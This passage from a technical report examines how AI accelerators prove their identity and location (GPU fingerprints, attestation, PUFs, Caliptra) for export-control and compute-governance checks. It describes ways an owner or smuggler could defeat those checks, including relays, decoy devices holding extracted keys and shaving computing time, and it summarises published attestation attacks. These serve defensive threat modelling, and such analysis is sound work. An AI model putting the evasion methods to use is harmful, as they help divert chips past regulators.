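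The test also included only GPUs that were already in the records. The verifier always chose the closest record, so it would have identified any outside GPU as one of the 24. A real check needs a limit on the accepted distance. Tee and Happel note that fingerprints from the same GPU occasionally differ a lot, and a limit loose enough to accept those runs might also accept other GPUs. Accepting the better of two runs also gives an impostor two attempts.

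The differences may not lie entirely in the chips. Nobody moved a GPU to another server during the test, so cooling, clock settings or something else about the server could have contributed. The developers improved the program by trial and error, without a detailed understanding of Nvidia's hardware. Manufacturers switch off a few faulty multiprocessors on large GPUs, and variation in which ones they switch off may contribute to the fingerprint. If it contributes much, two chips with the same multiprocessors switched off could look alike.

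Tee and Happel measured each GPU in 20 runs, which took about a minute in total. They list temperature changes, power cycling, transport and ageing as still to be tested. They also didn't test whether an attacker could imitate the function.

### Why computing time matters

A run takes about 2.9 seconds. The signal's journey takes a few thousandths of a second, and the verifier sees only the total. Suppose an attacker could hide or save 1% of the computing time, or 29 milliseconds. This is an assumed figure, but it would allow the GPU to be

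29 × 100 km = 2,900 km

farther away over optical fibre. A radio link, whose signals travel at nearly the full speed of light, would stretch this to about 4,300 kilometres. To keep the error below 100 kilometres, the verifier would need to know the shortest possible computing time to within 1 millisecond, or 0.03% of the run.

An attacker might save 29 milliseconds in several ways. Running the GPU's clock 1% faster would be enough if the whole program sped up in proportion. The program begins with a warm-up, which an owner might be able to skip by keeping the GPU busy beforehand. A better programmer might also find a quicker way to run the same race. Any variation in honest GPUs' running times would add to the problem, because the verifier has to allow for the slower times. Tee and Happel discuss these risks but report only the average length of a run.

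The fingerprint itself has to arrive in time. If the GPU instead gave a quick signed reply for the timing and a slow fingerprint for the identity, a decoy near the landmark could sign the quick reply with a stolen key and pass the fingerprint challenge to the real GPU abroad.

Shortening the race to 2.9 milliseconds would limit the attacker's gain from a 1% time saving to 2.9 kilometres, and ordinary network delay would become the main source of error. The verifier could run many such races in succession, each with its own seed and time limit, so that a relay would have to make up the full extra travel time in every one. It is unknown whether such short races would still tell GPUs apart. The browser race took about 50 milliseconds on phones, and its accuracy was poor.

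### Tests that would settle the question

As in a reliability test, testers would need about 3,000 GPUs of one model, including chips from the same wafer, to show that fewer than one in a thousand fails. Those GPUs would also form 4.5 million pairs, enough to look for false acceptances at a rate of around one in a million. The testers should set the accepted distance in advance and leave some GPUs out of the records to serve as unknown devices.

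Swapping GPUs between servers would show whether the fingerprint moves with the chip. Tests on the same GPUs should then cover high and low temperatures, restarts, shipping, different power limits and each new driver, because a driver update stopped the GTX 295 fingerprint from working. The long ageing test described earlier for large processors could also cover these fingerprints if the GPUs repeated their enrolled seeds every month.

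For timing, the testers would publish the full spread of running times and offer a reward to anyone who could produce a correct fingerprint faster. They would have to base the time limit on the fastest result, with a margin for improvements nobody has found yet.

The hardest test is whether an attacker can imitate the enrolled GPU. The attacker may own it for months before moving it, can run any number of seeds on it, and can read the program, which Tee and Happel have published. If the order of arrival depends mostly on one fixed travel time per multiprocessor, the attacker has only 132 such times to learn for an H200, and a modelling attack might need little data. The attacker could also avoid simulating the race from scratch by running it on a second H200, with delays altered slightly so that its multiprocessors reach the counter in the same order as the enrolled GPU's. A fair trial would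 give several skilled teams the hardware and plenty of time to attempt the imitation.

Tee and Happel suggest preparing many different fingerprinting functions, so that an attacker who had defeated the known ones would still have to worry about new ones. But the verifier can use a function only on GPUs that ran it at enrolment. The maker would therefore have to invent the reserve functions before selling the chips and keep them secret for years.

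Enrolment could take a long time, since each seed is safe to use only once. With eight runs per seed, as in the experiment, enrolling enough seeds for one check a day for five years would take nearly 12 hours of measurement per GPU before it left the factory. Fewer runs per seed or a shorter race would reduce this time, but might also reduce accuracy.

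## Choosing an identity scheme for AI accelerators

GPU fingerprints aren't ready for routine use, but a modern AI accelerator already has a secret key that its maker put into the chip to identify it. A buyer or regulator has to decide whether that key is enough against the adversary they expect, and whether a PUF, a package fingerprint or a dielet would add anything.

### How accelerators prove their identity now

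Nvidia's data-centre GPUs use attestation, in which the device signs a statement about its identity and state and a remote verifier checks it. Attestation is part of confidential computing, a group of features meant to hide a customer's data from whoever runs the server. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe how the chip starts securely, and *EnclaveX* (2026) explains its signing keys. A check goes roughly as follows:

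1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a private signing key into the GPU's fuses and certifies the matching public key.
2. Each time the GPU starts, circuitry on the chip checks that Nvidia signed the firmware. The GPU then creates an attestation key and signs its public half with the permanent key.
3. The verifier sends a random number. The GPU puts it in a report on its firmware and configuration, and signs the report with the attestation key.
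4. The verifier follows the signatures back to Nvidia's own certificate and compares the report with what it expects.

In a post on Nvidia's developer site, Nertney and Mandakolathur write that software, firmware and the host computer never have access to the permanent key. They don't mention a PUF. Outsiders can't easily check the details, so *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) reconstructs the system from scattered documents and experiments, and fills the gaps with reasoned guesses.

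AMD's server processors also sign with a key unique to each chip. The processor derives this key from a secret root seed and its firmware version, so updating the firmware changes the key.

### Where a PUF can fit

Caliptra is an open-source security block for data-centre processors, including GPUs. According to its specification, published by the industry group CHIPS Alliance (2025), Google and Microsoft have committed to using it in their own cloud chips, and AMD in its server chips. Nvidia engineers contributed to the specification. The block takes up about a quarter of a square millimetre.

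Each chip receives a 512-bit secret seed during manufacture and stores it in fuses only in scrambled form. At start-up, the hardware unscrambles the seed with another key, derives the chip's identity key from the seed and erases the unscrambled copy. According to a footnote, the unscrambling key may be shared by a whole class of chips or come from a PUF in each chip, "with the latter preferred".

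The choice matters most when an attacker wants many identities. Let f be the cost of reading one chip's fuses and p the cost of reading an unscrambling key from one chip. Copying n identities then costs

p + nf with a shared key

n(f + p) with a PUF in each chip.

Suppose f is $1,000 and p is $20,000. Copying one identity costs $21,000 with either scheme. Copying a hundred costs $120,000 with a shared key and $2.1 million with PUFs.

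In this design, the PUF protects a stored secret rather than serving as the identity. Axiado, a chip vendor, describes a version of Caliptra in which a PUF provides the device secret. In both designs, a remote verifier receives only a signature and has to trust what the maker says about where the key came from.

### Attacks on attestation since 2025

Recent attacks have mostly targeted the processor beside the GPU. In confidential mode, an Nvidia GPU works with an Intel or AMD processor that has its own protected area and attestation key. The processor encrypts the data it stores in its memory modules, but someone with access to the server can record the encrypted traffic.

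In 2025, researchers attacked processors using an interposer, a small board that fits between the processor and its memory. Intel (2025) describes how the WireTap attack matched encrypted values to the original data to build a dictionary. This is possible when the same data always encrypts in the same way, which was also the weakness in DARPA's example protocol for SHIELD. WireTap and a related attack, Battering RAM, worked on third-generation Xeon processors with DDR4 memory.

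A team from Georgia Tech and Purdue then extended WireTap to newer Xeons with DDR5 memory, in an attack called *TEE.fail*. They extracted attestation keys from machines that passed Intel's checks as fully up to date. According to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, anyone with such a key can assure a customer that a machine is secure while reading the customer's data.

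According to the same article, Nvidia's attestation reports didn't identify the virtual machine using the GPU, so an attacker could present a valid report from one GPU on behalf of another. The attack didn't require the GPU's private key, so keeping that key in a PUF would not have prevented it.

The companies also disagree about who should stop such attacks. Nertney and Mandakolathur list protection against interposers on memory buses among Nvidia's goals, but exclude "sophisticated physical attacks" and attacks that only block service. Intel considers interposer attacks out of scope, although Nvidia's system depends on Intel or AMD to protect that memory.

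*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted the root seed from AMD's EPYC Milan, a first-generation SEV-SNP chip, by running custom code on its security processor. An attacker with the root seed can also compute the keys for newer firmware, so a signature no longer proves that the owner has installed the update. A PUF wouldn't prevent this if the compromised firmware could read the PUF-derived secret.

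*TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that the organisation running a machine, such as a cloud company, should also endorse it. A customer would then reject a valid report from a machine run by an attacker. This helps only if the customer trusts the organisation.

### Why a relay attack defeats a perfect PUF

Suppose a regulator wants to confirm that a certain GPU is still in a data centre in Oslo, but its owner has shipped it to another country. Give the GPU a perfect PUF, one that never makes an error and that nobody can copy or predict. The check could still go like this:

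1. The regulator sends a fresh challenge to the address in Oslo.
2. A cheap computer there forwards it to the GPU abroad.
3. The GPU gives the right answer, because it is the enrolled GPU.
4. The computer in Oslo passes the answer back.

A regulator can tell from a valid PUF response that the GPU exists and that its owner can reach it, but not where it is. Making the PUF harder to copy doesn't help locate the GPU, because the owner doesn't need to copy the PUF to hide the GPU's location.

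A strict time limit can expose a distant relay, subject to the network and computing delays discussed in the previous section. An inspector can also go to Oslo, disconnect the server from the network and challenge the GPU directly.

The borrowed report in TEE.fail was a relay too, but a customer worried about data theft has an easier remedy. The GPU can sign the key for the customer's encrypted connection together with the random number:

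signed value = Hash(random number ‖ connection key).

If the matching private key never leaves the GPU, only the GPU that signed the report can decrypt the customer's data. A dishonest cloud company therefore gains nothing by borrowing a report from another GPU. This protection doesn't help the regulator, because the owner wants the connection to reach the real GPU, wherever it is.

### Three adversaries

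The right scheme depends on who the attacker is and how long they have the GPU. The table compares how well five schemes work against a dishonest dealer, a thief in transit and an owner who wants to deceive a remote regulator.

| Scheme | Dealer | Thief in transit | Owner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stored key | Exposes a wrong model or unit | Exposes a swap, but not a copied key | Fails against a relay or an extracted key |
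| PUF-protected key | As for a stored key | Makes the key harder to copy | Fails against a relay, but makes the key harder to extract |
| GPU fingerprint | Could help where the GPU has no usable key | Could expose a swap | Could expose a decoy with a stolen key, if the timing is precise enough |
| Package fingerprint | Exposes sanding and new markings | Can show that someone opened the package | Useful to a visiting inspector |
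| Dielet | Allows a check without a server | Allows a check at every stop | Needs a visiting inspector, and the owner has time to move it |

### The dealer

A dealer may sell a cheap GPU as an expensive one, a used GPU as new, or a different unit from the one on the invoice. Most dealers have no laboratory, and a new label on the lid doesn't change the key inside. The existing stored key is therefore a good defence, provided the buyer checks it themselves, because a dealer's screenshot of a successful check isn't evidence. The buyer should install the GPU in their own server, send it a fresh random number, and compare the certified identity with the order.

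A used GPU will pass this check unless there is a record of its earlier use. Nvidia could create that record by logging each GPU's first attestation. Replacing the stored key with a PUF wouldn't help detect used GPUs.

Cheaper cards may have no key to check. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that Nvidia's attestation requires data-centre hardware, so someone renting a consumer Blackwell card can't rely on it. The paper proposes identifying the card by differences in memory timing, combined with its network location. Such a fingerprint is most useful when the card has no other identity, but a dealer could still defeat it by relaying the customer's program to another card.

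A provider that rents out a GPU can also swap it after the customer's first check. *PAL*M* (2026), an attestation scheme for AI models, treats the GPU hardware as trusted and does not cover physical swaps. A customer can reduce this risk by repeating the check at random times and requiring the same identity each time.

Package fingerprints and dielets are convenient in a warehouse because they can be checked without powering the GPU. They are worth the expense mainly for buyers who resell large numbers of GPUs without installing them.

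### The thief

A thief with access to a shipment can keep a GPU, swap it for another, or copy its secrets and send it on. A swap is easy to catch if the maker sends the buyer a list of the expected identities by a separate route. If the thief keeps the GPU, an identity scheme won't stop it from working. A chip that needs regular approval to run would be less attractive to steal. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) attributes this advantage to schemes in which several parties must authorise a training run.

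Copying a key is the hardest attack to notice, because the buyer receives the right GPU and it passes every check. Months later, the thief can impersonate it. Caliptra defends against this by letting the owner burn up to 32 bytes of fresh random data into spare fuses when a new chip arrives. The chip combines this data with its original seed to produce a second identity key, which the owner records and uses from then on. A thief who copied the seed in transit can't compute the new key without the new data.

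When the chip arrives, its original identity is the only cryptographic evidence that the new key belongs to it, and the thief may already have that identity. CHIPS Alliance therefore warns owners to protect the set-up of the new key from remote interception. Connecting to the GPU directly, on an isolated network, would do this. The method also fails if a thief reads the fuses later, for example when the chip goes back for repair.

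A PUF-protected seed is harder to steal because reading the fuses isn't enough. The thief has to measure the PUF while the chip is running, which usually means opening the package. An inspector who compares the package with its enrolled fingerprint may then notice the damage. The two methods work well together for valuable shipments, since the key identifies the silicon and the fingerprint shows whether someone has opened the package.

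### The owner

An owner can keep a GPU for years and buy spares to practise attacks on, destroying a few if necessary. If the regulator sets no time limit on responses, a relay is enough to fool the check, whether the key comes from fuses or a PUF. With a time limit, the owner's best option may be to extract the key and put it in a decoy near the regulator's landmark. A PUF is useful here because it can make each decoy more expensive to produce.

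A package fingerprint only helps if someone inspects it, but the inspector doesn't need to see every GPU. Suppose the owner has registered 10,000 GPUs and secretly moved 100 of them. An inspector who asks to see 300 GPUs, chosen at random by serial number, has about a 95% chance of choosing at least one that is missing. If only ten are missing, the chance falls to 26%. Sampling is therefore better at catching large-scale diversion than the loss of a few chips.

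The inspector should choose which GPUs to check on arrival, so that the owner has no time to bring back any that have been moved. Each chosen GPU should then sign a fresh random number while disconnected from any outside network. The signature shows that the right key is present, and the package fingerprint helps show that the key is still in the original GPU.

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, set a similar standard for checking past behaviour: an owner shouldn't be able to tamper with a large number of devices undetected. They consider this insufficient for promises about future use, because an owner who no longer minds being caught can break the seal. For those promises, the enclosure has to disable the accelerator before the owner can extract its keys.

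### What an attack is worth

SHIELD was meant for parts so cheap that a dielet had to cost less than a cent. Accelerators change the calculation on both sides. Suppose an attacker needs $250,000 of equipment, about the price of the set-up used to reopen debugging on the RP2350, and $2,000 of labour for each key. Someone who gains $5 from each fake chip would lose money on every one. If the gain is $10,000 per GPU, the attacker breaks even after

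250,000/(10,000 − 2,000) ≈ 32 GPUs,

or four servers with eight GPUs each. These figures are invented, and extracting a key from a current GPU could cost much more. But the equipment is a fixed cost, so a large smuggling operation can spread it over thousands of chips. A government that wants the chips for military use may not need to break even.

The defender can afford more too. As a rough guess, Petrie and Aarne put the acceptable extra cost of protection at 1% to 2% in normal circumstances, 5% if regulations require it and 20% with high-level support. For a GPU that sells for $30,000, 1% is $300, or 30,000 times SHIELD's target cost for a dielet. That could pay for a security block, a tamper-evident seal and an occasional inspection.

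Makers haven't designed today's attestation for an adversary with that kind of budget. The Caliptra specification excludes attacks that open the package from its scope, although it recommends shielding the fuses. A regulator who expects owners to open GPUs therefore needs stronger evidence than a product's use of Caliptra or Nvidia's confidential computing.

### Packages with several dies

A large accelerator may combine several processor dies and memory stacks in one package. The identity key is in only one of those dies, so a valid signature proves nothing directly about the rest. The same is true of a PUF that measures one die.

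The Caliptra 2.0 specification, for example, allows one active security controller to serve every chiplet (separate die) in a package. The main chiplet starts first, then sends firmware to the others over the links inside the package. Checking the firmware's signatures shows that the code is genuine, but a substituted chiplet could also accept it.

To cover the whole package, each chiplet could have its own key or PUF. The main chiplet would challenge the others at start-up and include their identities in its signed report:

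report = Sign(random number ‖ main identity ‖ Hash(other identities)).

The verifier would compare this with the set of dies that the maker recorded for that package. The maker should enrol the dies while they are still on the wafer. If the first enrolment takes place after assembly, any die that the packaging plant has substituted will become part of the official record.

Another option is to derive one key from all the dies, much as Sandia proposed for a chip and its board. If each of ten dies fails to reproduce its secret once in a million attempts, the combined key fails about once in 100,000. But repairers don't normally replace individual dies inside a finished package, so requiring the original set of parts causes fewer problems there than on a circuit board.

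Memory stacks are harder to authenticate because they often come from a different company, which would have to build an identity into each stack and share the enrolment records with the accelerator maker. Until it does, the accelerator maker can test a stack's speed and behaviour, but a close substitute could pass these tests.

### Enrolment, repair and replacement

Problems during manufacture can undermine any of these schemes. CHIPS Alliance lists several threats to Caliptra chips at this stage. Someone might put the same seed into several devices, leak the seeds, or intercept a chip's request for a certificate and substitute their own. A certificate obtained that way could let a small circuit board pass as a GPU, which would be useful to an owner who needed decoys.

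Caliptra 2.0 can generate the seed inside the chip with its own random number generator, so no outside machine has to supply it. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* recommends that the certifying authority keep its key in a dedicated security module on an isolated factory network. For its network switch trays, Nvidia has a separate certifying authority at each manufacturing facility, under a common Nvidia root, so if one site goes bad, Nvidia could revoke that site's certificates without affecting the rest. A maker should also look for duplicate public keys.

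None of this helps detect a chip that was altered before enrolment, because a matching PUF response shows only that nobody has replaced the chip since then. To find such alterations, the maker has to open some chips and compare them with the design. If every chip contains the same hidden circuit, opening one may be enough. If only one in a thousand does, the maker needs to open about 3,000 for a 95% chance of finding one. At $30,000 per GPU, that would destroy $90 million of hardware.

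Repairs create later opportunities for cheating. Suppose 5% of a 10,000-GPU fleet fails each year. An owner who only has to report the failures could report 500 working GPUs as dead, which would remove them from the register, and then sell them. A regulator could require the owner to hand over each dead GPU, and could check the package fingerprint of any that can no longer sign. When a GPU is replaced, the maker should enrol the new unit and retire the old one in a single transaction, so that both can't be active at once.

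Resale is simpler, because the factory identity stays the same. If the spare fuses on a used Caliptra chip are already full, the new owner can't add random data of their own. The chip can still prove its identity, but anyone who copied its secrets from those fuses while a previous owner had it can keep impersonating it.

### Signatures must be replaceable

A device's identity also depends on the signature algorithm. A large enough quantum computer could use Shor's algorithm to derive a private key from an elliptic-curve public key. An attacker who got the maker's private key this way could forge its signatures and certify any device, which a PUF cannot prevent. The newer post-quantum standards are designed to resist this attack.

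Caliptra 2.0 prepares for this by signing each of its certificates twice, once with a conventional elliptic-curve algorithm and once with ML-DSA-87, a standardized post-quantum algorithm. The factory therefore certifies two identity keys for each chip. If the verifier requires both signatures, a forger has to break both algorithms. CHIPS Alliance says version 2.1 adds ML-KEM, a post-quantum method of agreeing on encryption keys, and countermeasures against attacks that extract secrets by measuring properties such as power use.

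Replacing a key is easier than replacing an algorithm. Caliptra has fuses for revoking individual firmware-signing keys, and CHIPS Alliance lists four bits for elliptic-curve keys and four for ML-DSA keys. But the start-up code is permanent, so a chip can't check its first firmware with an algorithm that code doesn't support. A buyer who expects to use an accelerator for several years should ask which algorithms the permanent code supports and how the maker would re-certify the chip if one of them failed.

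If a signature algorithm is broken, updated firmware could derive a new kind of key from the chip's secret seed, whether the seed comes from fuses or a PUF. However, the maker must also link the new key to the old chip, and a signature with the old key can't reliably do that once such signatures can be forged. It is much safer to certify the second key in the factory.

### PUFs in proposals for AI governance

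Writers on AI governance focus more on what a chip's identity could support than on how the chip gets it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews 20 hardware mechanisms and mentions PUFs as a potential way to identify chips for a registry, but says they need more research. Ansari also argues that hardware for treaties should aim to make tampering evident, as nuclear safeguards do, because preventing tampering entirely isn't realistic.

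A registry can be started without PUFs, using existing keys and serial numbers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates a registry of chip owners and locations as highly feasible and achievable in less than a year. The hard part is checking the entries, so Belfield combines an audited registry with timed location checks.

Some proposals would use a chip's identity to control what it can do. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a sealed enclosure that erases the accelerator's signing key if someone tampers with the enclosure. Verifiers would then reject the chip, even if it still worked. A PUF made from the enclosure could do something similar without storing a key, if damage to the enclosure reliably changed the PUF's response.

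Other controls barely need a secret. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) cites a PUF tutorial, but as Ansari explains the design, its ring oscillators provide randomness rather than a fingerprint. Thousands of small circuits across the chip each generate a random number and use a public key in permanent memory to check licences. A licence has to cover these numbers, so nobody can reuse an old licence. An attacker gains nothing useful by reading the public key. But the licence issuer still has to know which chip it is approving and where that chip is, so identity and relay attacks remain problems.

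O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) treat protection against well-resourced physical attackers as an open challenge for all such designs in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with new built-in protection would displace older ones in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a maker starts work. For a maker that began in December 2026, that would be between 2030 and 2034. Rules that apply sooner will have to rely mainly on the keys that GPUs already have.

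### Smuggling and US location bills

O'Gara and colleagues cite evidence of large-scale diversion of AI chips to countries under US export controls. A diverted chip is usually genuine, so it will pass an identity check at its destination even though its paperwork names the wrong buyer or place. A chip's identity helps investigators only if someone recorded which customer received it and later asks that customer to produce it. If the chip then turns up somewhere else, investigators can use its key to trace it to the original sale, even if a smuggler has changed every label.

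The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require a way to track the location of advanced AI chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), summarising a report by MIT Technology Review, lists three possible methods: facility inspections, company attestations, and signals from the chips themselves. Inspectors can check both a chip's key and its package fingerprint. A company attestation here is a statement by the company, not one signed by a chip, so it offers no technical protection against a dishonest owner. A location signal needs a time limit and a protected key, or a relay will defeat it.

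The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could implement them, though they put nothing in writing. The association and Nvidia may have different capabilities in mind. It is feasible now to build a GPU that reports its country when the owner is honest, but making that report reliable against an owner who can attack the chip in a laboratory is still a research problem.

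Nvidia has begun requiring something similar. Some overseas cloud companies will have to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence, and IANS reports that its results are for audits by the Commerce Department. Nvidia hasn't explained whether the tool can prevent smuggling.

Congress had not passed a location requirement by early December 2026, but senators were considering three chip-security bills, including the Chip Security Act, for the annual defence bill. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, puts the chance that at least a couple of the proposed chip measures will pass at up to 65%. Foster also plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require an advanced GPU to have a licence to operate and to prove that it has one before connecting.
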